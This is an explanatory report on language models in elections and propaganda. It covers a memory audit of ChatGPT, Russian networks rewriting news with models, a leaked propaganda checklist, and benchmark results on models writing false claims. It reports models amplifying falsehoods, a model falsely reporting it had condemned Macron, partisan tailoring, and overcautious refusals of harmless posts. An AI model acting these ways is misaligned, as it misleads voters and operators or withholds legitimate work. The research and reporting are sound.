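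Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative changed its answers more than any other biographical detail. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for the open-weight Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. However, most people don't state their ideology when they ask about a topic like tariffs, and the experiment used single questions with no earlier conversation.

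### One question, two accounts

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may learn a user's politics without being told. Princeton University researchers tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. They published preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

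ChatGPT answered the same questions four times on each participant's own account, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two models from different companies scored each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being given the memory setting.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so answers with memory on and off would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers asked twice in each setting so they could measure this chance difference and subtract it. For example, if answers with memory on and off differed by 0.5 points on average, and two answers in the same setting differed by 0.4, memory would account for 0.1 points. The researchers found an effect of about that size, equal to 0.12 standard deviations.

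With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This shift was largest for questions about the news. ChatGPT made only two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly differed between memory on and off, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

Individual answers could change much more than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer scored at −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Memory moved that answer towards the user's party but also made it more balanced. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and one scored at −3 with it on that recommended the Democratic candidate. The Algorithms+Elections Project chose these as examples, and its figures may change as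 the analysis continues.

Emphasis can matter even in an answer that covers both sides. When a NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT about the crime record of Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, it replied that the record "draws sharp partisan divides" and gave the critics' case first. A voter who read only the first sentence would have seen mostly the Republican argument.

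### Partisan sites as sources

A chatbot can also pass on slant from the websites it searches. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on sites of unknown origin aimed at close races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites' articles in 19 of its answers to NPR's test questions, or about half. Google's products did not promote the sites.

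One of the questions was which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the *Beacon* presents itself as a southwest Michigan news source, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. NPR examined ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat, and a security firm linked them to a group of 37 sites.

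NPR asked about the races that the sites targeted, so ChatGPT would presumably cite the sites far less often when answering ordinary political questions. But the case weakens the sceptics' argument that an unknown website can't get attention. The *Beacon* didn't need regular readers, because ChatGPT showed its material to people who asked a relevant question. Those people may include Republicans and undecided voters, who would never have subscribed to a newsletter about McCann. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, that makes the sites more of a persuasion risk than a polarisation risk.

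### Whether small slants add up

A model that leans slightly left for everyone would move Democrats and Republicans in the same direction and, if they responded equally, leave the gap between them unchanged. Personalised slant widens the gap because it moves Democrats left and Republicans right. The average shift in the Princeton audit was tiny, but it followed this pattern.

The main reason to take this possibility seriously is the number of people who could be affected. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. In May, 15% of registered American voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). Many more see AI summaries in search results without looking for them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, an experiment with 2,004 people, found that such summaries moved opinions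 more when they appeared at the top of the page. Users also can't easily notice a slant of a tenth of a point, because they never see the answers other people get.

On the other side, a slanted answer still has to change the reader's mind. Suppose that a completely one-sided answer, scored at 3, moves a reader by 6 points out of 100, and that weaker slants have proportionally smaller effects. The audit's shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, so one answer would move its reader by

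6 × 0.08 / 3 = 0.16 points

Among people who use chatbots for politics, Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions, which widens the gap between them by 0.32 points. If these users make up 15% of each party, the gap in the whole electorate grows by about 0.05 points.

Repetition changes the result, but how much depends on how quickly the effect fades. If 40% of it remains after a month, roughly 80% remains after a week. For someone who asks one political question a week, the effects then build up to

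0.32 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.32 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.6 points

and never go beyond that. Across the electorate, this comes to about a quarter of a point, on a gap that was 50 points to begin with. If nothing faded, six months of weekly questions would widen the gap among users by more than 8 points. The evidence on fading makes the lower figure more plausible, although people who consult a chatbot every day would exceed it.

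The calculation also leaves out what people would have read or watched instead. A Republican who asks ChatGPT about tariffs with memory on gets a slightly friendlier answer than a Democrat, but both answers may be far closer to the centre than the cable channels they watch. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support this more hopeful view, since even a flattering chatbot brought people's choices closer together. But slanted answers push people further apart if they would otherwise have read nothing about politics, or a straight report from a news agency.

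Researchers could test this directly by turning ChatGPT's memory on for half of a large group of volunteers and off for the other half throughout a campaign, then measuring how far apart the Democrats and Republicans in each half had moved.

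## What propaganda operations have done with language models

Propagandists were rewriting the news with language models within a year of ChatGPT's release. Researchers know a good deal about this because some propagandists published the models' output without reading it. Models often add a remark about how they followed their instructions, and the published remarks show what the propagandists asked for. Outsiders would otherwise have to guess this from the articles.

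### DCWeekly stops copying and starts rewriting

DCWeekly looked like an American news site, with a professional template, constant new stories and a staff of invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used it to plant false stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The ordinary news on the site was probably there to make the false stories believable.

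Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site's ordinary news in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*. They analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023, using an archive of the site they had downloaded before the exposure.

Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word and replaced the source's name with their own. Most came from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American website, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched an article that another outlet had published the same day. One article from the first day of the new wording included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

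Other leaked notes described the articles' slant. According to one, the article followed a context that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Another mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose what to run. It gave a Fox News report on alleged abuses by the tax authorities a score of 75, on the grounds that the report could affect trust in government agencies.

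The operators had paid almost nothing for the copied articles, so the model can't have saved them the writers' wages that Musser estimated. It did give them a wider choice of material. A site that copies has to find articles that already have the right slant, whereas a model can add the slant to a Fox News report or translate a Russian report. New wording also makes the copying harder to detect with a search engine.

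The site also published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had earlier. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown for comparison, to avoid exaggerating the gain. They still can't rule out that the operators changed something else in September, such as the number of people working on the site.

The evidence on topics is harder to interpret. The researchers used a program that divides each article among 28 topics, and calculated the article's entropy from the share *p* of each topic:

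*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article is divided more evenly among topics. With natural logarithms, an article split 92 to 8 between two topics scores 0.28, and one split 83 to 17 scores 0.46. DCWeekly's average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and it also rose with every other number of topics the researchers tried.

The score measures the mixture of subjects within each article, so a site with fifty articles, each on a different subject, could score 0. Wack and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the site covered more subjects, but it might only mean that the rewritten articles each mixed more subjects, for instance because the model worked Biden or Ukraine into stories about something else.

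The change of sources is better evidence, since Fox News and the Russian state media cover more subjects than the few hyperpartisan sites DCWeekly had copied from. A second program scored whether articles from June and October 2023 dealt with particular subjects. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. They accept that the operators may not have planned any of these changes.

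To test whether the rewritten articles were less persuasive, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They had 880 American adults read an article and rate their agreement with its main point. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the website about equally credible with either set.

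The operators published more than twice as much, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect per reader. However, the survey covered only one subject and 20 articles, and its respondents had signed up to read what the researchers gave them, so it doesn't measure how many people read DCWeekly by choice.

The operation continued after it was exposed. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, reports that by March 2024 Clemson researchers had connected DCWeekly to new sites that imitated defunct American newspapers, with addresses such as miamichron.com and chicagochron.com.

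### Ten instructions for the French sites

Those sites were the start of a much larger network, which researchers call CopyCop. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. Its report on Storm-1516 (2025) lists DCWeekly as one of the network's early members. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for the Russian operation that plants many of its false stories on the network's sites.

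Recorded Future published its first report on CopyCop on 9 May 2024. The next day, according to VIGINUM, Dougan registered at least 84 new web addresses. By March 2025 the agency could link 293 sites to him, and most of their material was press articles that a language model had reworded.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) presents PROPAGIA, a collection of 2,646 French articles that 84 of these sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites were already going offline, so the collection contains what the researchers could still reach and isn't a random sample.

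They then had a language model search the articles for leaked instructions and similar traces. It found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles altogether, or about 9% of the collection:

- In 115 articles, the model commented on its task, for instance by noting that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron.
- In 81, mostly on one site, it claimed an identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience.
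- In 42, it left English in a French text.

These counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgement. Some of the English may not come from a model. One published example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts", is a line that blogging software adds automatically.

By far the most informative leak was in an article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The article opened with a checklist of ten instructions and the model's report on how it had followed each one.

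| Type of instruction | What the operators asked for | What the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Extract the source article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance and the people, and add nobody whom the source doesn't mention | Done |
| Hiding the source | Don't mention other media | Removed *Le Point*, Britannica and others |
| Condemnation | Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership | Added all three |
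| Domestic grievance | Concentrate on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them | The source didn't, but the model worked in some criticism anyway |
| Praise | Write positively about Vladimir Putin | Added praise for his "clear-sighted and objective vision" |

Some instructions on the list conflict, because the model was not supposed to write about people not mentioned in the source but had to condemn two presidents and praise a third whatever the source was about.

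The article doesn't match the report either. It praises Putin and complains vaguely about Zelensky, but it never mentions Macron. As evidence that it had condemned Macron, the model quoted the words "We firmly oppose", which refer to conspiracy theories in the article. A propagandist who relied on the checklist would have believed that the article attacked Macron.

Other articles followed the instructions more closely. One about thefts of expensive bicycles blamed Macron's government for worsening a bad economic situation by ignoring the problem.

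### Measurable traces in the articles

If the operators gave similar instructions for many articles, the effects should be visible across the collection. Icard and colleagues compared the collection with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

| Measure | Mainstream press | Propaganda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |
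| Articles that share more than half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |

The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation. A low score is consistent with the instruction not to mention other media, because removing a quotation's source often means removing the quotation too. But newspaper reporters also interview people, which a rewriting program can't do, so its articles might score lower than newspapers' even without that instruction.

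The objectivity score compares two counts. If *O* is the number of factual markers, mainly names, dates and figures, and *S* the number of subjective ones, such as evaluative adjectives and the word "we", then

objectivity = *O* / (*O* + *S*)

The score is the share of a passage's markers that are factual rather than subjective, so a passage with 15 factual and 5 subjective markers scores 0.75, and one with 11 and 9 scores 0.55. It doesn't depend on whether the facts are true, so an invented story full of names and dates would count as objective. The propaganda sites scored lower on 19 of 20 topics, all except the Epstein scandal, which was the topic of the article with the checklist.

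One article in ten shared most of its sentences with another, even after Icard and colleagues had removed exact duplicates. This is surprising because researchers had feared that language models would end the copying that used to expose propaganda networks, and the checklist told the model to make its text different from the source. These operators were not making full use of language models' ability to reword text.

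The propaganda articles were also more negative in tone. One of the sentiment classifiers scored them as more negative towards the end, where a writer would naturally add a condemnation to somebody else's report.

All these differences fit the ten instructions, but the complete list comes from a single article. The leaked remark about Macron suggests that at least one of the instructions applied elsewhere too. Icard and colleagues go further and conclude that the operators systematically applied a fixed set of instructions. That is plausible, but the operators may have varied the instructions by site or by month. The two collections also differ in many other ways, including who wrote the articles and why, and comparing averages can't show which of these factors caused the differences.

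Recorded Future had reported that the operation used uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. Test results from Icard and colleagues are consistent with that model family but match models from the French company Mistral more closely, so the exact model remains unknown.

### Positions first, events second

The research pipeline starts from what each camp's outlets have published about an event and can leave a side blank when it finds nothing, whereas the French checklist starts from the conclusions. For a report on Biden's emissions pledge, the pipeline would look for what right-leaning outlets wrote about costs and China. An article that followed the checklist would attack Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian army, even if they had nothing to do with the pledge.

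These articles aren't presented as reports of what a camp thinks, so they can't misreport it. DCWeekly was closer to the research systems because its instructions named a real party, the Republicans. But the operators seem to have used the party to set each story's slant, much as a persona prompt does, and none of the leaked notes mentions checking what Republicans had said.

Fixed positions also make propaganda clumsy. Readers are likely to notice when an article about Epstein abruptly includes praise for Putin. An operator who wanted to sound like a French conservative would do better with something like the research pipeline, which would supply arguments that French conservatives actually use. Faithfulness is useful to propagandists too, though these operators evidently didn't try for it in their routine articles.

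The propagandists took more care with the false stories they planted. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026), a French official says they "read our press" and understand French debates well. The difference between the two kinds of material is relevant to who sees them.

### The rewritten news finds few readers

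By June 2024, the CopyCop network had created 120 new sites and invented over 1,000 journalists, but its AI-written articles had "little to no amplification on social media", according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The one exception was a French site that had begun to carry articles probably written by people.

The pattern was similar a year later. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) examined 35 sites that the operators had registered for American readers that January. Only six had carried one of the operation's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

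Nobody has published visitor numbers for the sites. The operators once ran software that probably counted visits, but they left it off the new sites in 2024, apparently to avoid detection, so they may not know the numbers either. The closest available figure is for REST Media, a related website that for a long time used Storm-1516's accounts for promotion. *Disinformation update* (gnidaproject, 2026) reports that most of REST Media's articles got fewer than a thousand views. The site closed in March 2026.

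The articles could have other uses, such as filling the pages around a planted story and giving a new site some history before the operators need it. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence what chatbots learn. The pro-Democratic sites that ChatGPT cited during the midterms show that a site without regular readers can reach people through a chatbot. No comparable figures exist for CopyCop.

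Some AI-made political material is widely viewed. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 26 YouTube channels that drew almost two billion views (*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, 2026). But these were videos, which YouTube recommends to users, and the channels look more like a business than a campaign for a cause.

### Planted stories get millions of views

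The false stories do much better. They typically begin with a faked or staged video, sometimes with amateur actors, and the operators pay for distribution. VIGINUM reports that one American account received $100 for a post, and a South African news site received about €620 for an article. Allied accounts then spread the story on X, where it regularly gets millions or tens of millions of views in total. A video that falsely accused Tim Walz, the 2024 Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of sexual assault passed five million views in less than a day.

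Two groups have added up the views for larger sets of stories. Huet and colleagues at the ratings company NewsGuard counted the views of stories about France and Germany. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) covers 15 campaigns against the Armenian government. The last column gives averages calculated from the other two.

| Target and period | False stories | Views on X | Average per story |
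|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, first half of 2025 | 12 | 97 million | 8.1 million |
| France and Germany, second half of 2025 | 18 | 147 million | 8.2 million |
| Armenia, June 2025 to June 2026 (sample) | 15 | 149.5 million | 10.0 million |

The two European rows allow a comparison between two kinds of website. Until mid-2025 the operators published their stories on sites that looked like local newspapers and were filled with AI-written news. From July they repeatedly used copies of real outlets instead, with the outlet's logo and a similar web address. The average audience per story barely changed. Other things may have changed at the same time, but this suggests that the websites, and the AI-written news on them, add little to the audience. Most of the audience seems to come from the accounts on X, as one would expect from the sceptics' argument about attention.

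Human propagandists had already reached large audiences without language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that Russia's Internet Research Agency reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 American election. The agency's 400 staff produced almost 1,000 items a week at the peak. DCWeekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. A model evidently helps a small team match the output of a large one, but that doesn't mean the small team will reach as many people.

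AI may still help Storm-1516 produce more of the stories that do spread. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the operation produced them twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian military intelligence paid for the operation's AI tools. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reports that the operation was targeting the Baltic states in September 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes false claims the operation spread about three Democratic Senate candidates before the American midterms.

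### From views to opinions

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so the 149.5 million views could have come from far fewer people, many of whom scrolled past. In DFRLab's sample, the same posts drew 175,781 interactions, or about one for every 850 views. The most viewed stories weren't the ones people responded to most.

| False story about Armenia | Views | Interactions per post |
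|---|---|---|
| The government would hand over territory | 24.1 million | 434 |
| It would ban recognition of the Armenian genocide | 12.9 million | 142 |
| The prime minister's wife was dating a Muslim man | 7 million | 751 |

Many of the viewers can't have been Armenian voters. About 91% of the posts were in English, and only two of the 15 campaigns included any in Armenian. DFRLab concludes that the operators wanted to change how foreigners saw Armenia. There were also websites for Armenian readers, where isolated Russian words appeared in otherwise fluent Armenian. This suggests machine translation, though DFRLab hasn't confirmed it.

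None of these studies measured whether the stories changed anyone's mind. Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories regularly reach categories three and four of the Breakout Scale, but a higher category means only that a story has spread further from where it started. Multiplying the views by the effect found in the survey of DCWeekly's articles would not reliably estimate how many people were persuaded, because the survey's respondents read a whole article and most people on X saw only a post.

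There is better evidence that the operation can influence what people talk about. Clemson researchers, whom VIGINUM cites, found that in the two days after Storm-1516 falsely accused Zelensky of having an Egyptian journalist murdered, the story appeared in 35% of all X posts that contained the word "Zelensky". This resembles agenda-setting, though many of the posts may have come from the operation's own accounts. Some members of Congress also cited the invented yachts when arguing against aid to Ukraine, but they may have opposed the aid already.

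The known cases could be unrepresentative. Researchers found the instructions because the operators published them by mistake, and a more careful operation would not leave that evidence. The number of operations may also grow. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the security firm Alethea said that generative AI had made it cheap enough for many more companies to sell influence services. The same article reports that three American agencies had cut the offices that exchanged information with private companies about foreign campaigns.

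### Partisan sites that look like local news

Americans use similar methods on one another. Journalists call partisan or low-quality websites that pose as local newspapers "pink slime", after a cheap meat product. The company Metric Media runs about a thousand of these sites. One of them, the *Scranton Reporter*, covers part of a closely fought congressional district in Pennsylvania. It ran many articles about the Republican incumbent's work on grants and round tables but did not cover the race.

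*Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (Williams, 2026), the source of that example, describes a Carnegie Mellon University study of 14,581 adverts posted by 310 Facebook pages. The adverts linked to 383 web domains, most of them pink slime. Before the 2020 and 2024 elections, spending on such adverts rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, and more of them were aimed at swing states.

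Left-leaning sites aimed more of their adverts at women and were seen more by people under 55, while right-leaning sites aimed more at men and were seen more by people over 55. Each side already tends to do well with its respective groups, so the adverts may have strengthened existing loyalties more than they won new supporters. The study didn't measure either effect.

This business was already buying adverts in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so language models did not create it. Templates and databases can fill a site with sports scores, and an editor can make a national story look local by adding a picture of someone from the area. The researchers warn that machine-written articles increasingly look like real reporters' work. But the owners spent millions of dollars to bring people to the sites, as one would expect if attracting readers costs more than producing text. They also posted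 articles in local Facebook groups, where people already trust one another.

### Campaigns text voters with AI

Election campaigns can reach voters more directly, through their phones. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used language models to text with voters before the midterms. Staff give a model approved material and instructions for talking to people. The model can then carry on thousands of conversations a day and note which issues matter to each voter. Some campaigns also use it to persuade voters.

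One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He told CBS News that the texts were another way of making voters feel heard.

Unlike covert propaganda, these texts have a known candidate behind them who has to answer for their content. They are also the closest real-world counterpart to the persuasion experiments, in which conversations moved opinions more than static messages did. But the number of conversations only measures output, because a voter in West Virginia can ignore the text or stop after one reply.

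## Whether refusals, labels and laws limit misuse

A student, a Republican campaign and a covert foreign operation could all send a model the same request for a conservative article on Biden's emissions pledge and get the same text. The student might quote it in an essay, the campaign might print it under the candidate's name, and the operation might post it under 500 invented names. Only the operation would be deceiving anyone, and it would do so after the model had written the article. Instructions for building a weapon are easier to guard against because they are dangerous whoever asks for them.

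Companies can train models to refuse some requests, publishers can label machine-written text, and governments can punish people who use it to deceive. But people can run open-weight models without supervision, and critics object that political argument is the speech that most needs protection.

### Requests to spread state propaganda

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots argued for almost any position researchers gave them. Models refuse more often when a request involves a harmful falsehood, though some hardly refuse at all. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals with claims that state propagandists were spreading at the time.

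The claims come from a monitoring system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Language models extract the claims, score how much harm each would do if it were false and widely believed, and check each one against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark samples 50 harmful claims a week from those that the check didn't find to be true.

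For each claim, the researchers asked 17 models for a social media post supporting it, using four versions of the request. None of the requests mentioned propaganda or the claim's origin. Another model then judged what each response had done with the claim:

- An amplified claim is more harmful than the original, for instance because the model has invented a source. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" to a claim that contained nothing of the kind.
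- A preserved claim appears at its original strength.
- A weakened claim appears without most or all of what made it harmful.

The integrity score is the share of responses that neither amplified nor preserved the claim. The table gives results for eight of the models, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test with harmless political facts.

| Model | Integrity | Amplified | Preserved | Weakened | Harmless claims written as asked |
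|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3 | 17.3 | 44.4 | 2.1 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.2 | 1.5 | 62.3 | 11.7 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 15.8 | 50.7 | 15.6 | 91 |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3 | 62.2 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 96 |

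The developer mattered much more than model size. All three Ministral models scored below 13, while all three Claude models scored above 86. A newer model can do worse than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 amplified or preserved 13% of the claims, compared with about 3% for the model before it.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time it was asked. It weakened more than a third of the claims and made none worse, but an operator who wanted the stronger versions could restore them by hand.

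The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched those of human raters 92.3% of the time, but its finer classifications matched only 84.6% of the time. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages.

The benchmark is also an easier test for safeguards than most partisan news would be. A model can refuse to support a false story about biological weapons because the story is false, but that reason doesn't apply to a request to rewrite a Fox News report with a sharper slant, which is what DCWeekly's operators wanted.

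### High scores from avoiding politics

A model that never wrote about politics would score 100 for integrity. To test for such blanket avoidance, Quelle and colleagues asked models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best integrity score, wrote only 70% of these posts as asked.

Some of the missing 30% may not have been refusals, because Haiku tends to add unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Either response would still annoy a press officer who wants a post about the Olympics.

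Subtracting how often a model writes propaganda from how often it writes harmless posts gives a rough measure of how well it distinguishes the two. The difference was 61 points for Haiku, 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 5 for Ministral 14B. So Haiku wasn't simply avoiding politics, though its caution did leave some legitimate requests unmet. Sol met almost all legitimate requests, but it wrote more than four times as much usable propaganda as Haiku.

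Another control used 50 well-supported statements that the Chinese government dislikes, such as those about the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96% of the harmless posts but 18% of the posts making these statements. Kimi K3 dropped from 88% to 24%, partly because its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship accounts for part of the Chinese models' integrity scores. Their explanation is convincing for claims that involve China, but Kimi wrote most of the harmless posts, so censorship alone can't explain why it refused so much of the propaganda.

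### Asking whether a claim is true

Chatbots do much better when people ask them about propaganda than when people ask them to write it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. In July, they asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

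NPR tested how well six chatbots and search engines spotted foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines offered only false information on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%).

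The chatbots' remaining answers, nearly a fifth, fell in between. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did the answer say that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

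Chatbots seem to have improved since 2024. According to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time, often citing John Mark Dougan's fake local newspapers. The questions and chatbots differed between tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The contrast with InfoOps Bench has at least two causes. NPR's chatbots could search the web, but the models in the benchmark could not. NPR's chatbots were also asked whether something happened, which gives a model more reason to correct a falsehood than an order to write a post does. Recognising a falsehood doesn't always stop a model from writing it up. In 61.9% of its responses, GPT-5.6 Luna pointed out that the claim was false or doubtful, and in 49.1% it amplified or preserved the claim. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of its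 responses did both, and an operator would delete the warning from those and post the rest.

Good answers also depend on someone having checked the story. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. Chatbots are therefore least reliable in the first hours after a story appears, or in places with few fact-checkers. Fact-checkers would also find no false claims to debunk in a partisan perspective made of true statements.

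### What the companies allow

OpenAI has the strictest rules on campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to draft emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if staff review every one. The AI text conversations that campaigns held with voters before the midterms would also break these rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds a ban on political adverts within ChatGPT.

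OpenAI says it set these rules to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. But it's unclear whether the rules cover a conservative article about an emissions pledge that doesn't mention any candidate, or how many articles count as "scaled".

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Under Anthropic's *Elections readiness* (2024), nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue. The company narrowed this rule in its *Usage policy update* (2025) after complaints that the ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that the company also dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting in November 2026.

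Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* mainly prohibits deception. Users may not invent people or news outlets, hide who is paying for a message, or send voters automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. They also may not set up networks of supposedly independent sites to influence chatbots' answers, a tactic similar to that of the pro-Democratic sites ChatGPT cited during the midterms. A campaign could have Claude write 10,000 partisan messages, as long as they were truthful and voters could tell who was behind them and that an AI had written them.

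Google also focuses on deception. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids intentionally misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, though Search Engine Journal notes that the company may make exceptions for educational, journalistic and artistic work. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid disinformation, but Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for Llama or the company's chatbot. He found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok.

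Anthropic's approach fits the problem better because deception distinguishes the covert operation from the student. It is also harder to enforce, because Anthropic may have to work out whether an article's named author exists, while OpenAI can see that someone has requested 10,000 campaign emails.

### Finding a few offenders among many users

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them, or all but about one. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet did so 90% of the time.

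Real users make far fewer harmful requests than legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, and that about 0.002% broke the election rules. In a million conversations, that would be 57,500 political ones and 20 violations. A filter that judged both kinds correctly 99% of the time would catch nearly all 20 violations, but it would also block about 575 legitimate conversations, or 29 for each violation. A stricter filter would catch few additional violations and block many more students, columnists and campaign volunteers.

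The 0.002% figure is rough. It comes from a sample of 250,000 conversations, so it probably represents about five of them, and it includes only the misuse that Anthropic recognised. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the election, again described misuse as rare.

Even rare misuse can matter, because a single operator can fill a website with articles. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company found them by investigating patterns of activity, which reveal more than any single request for an article.

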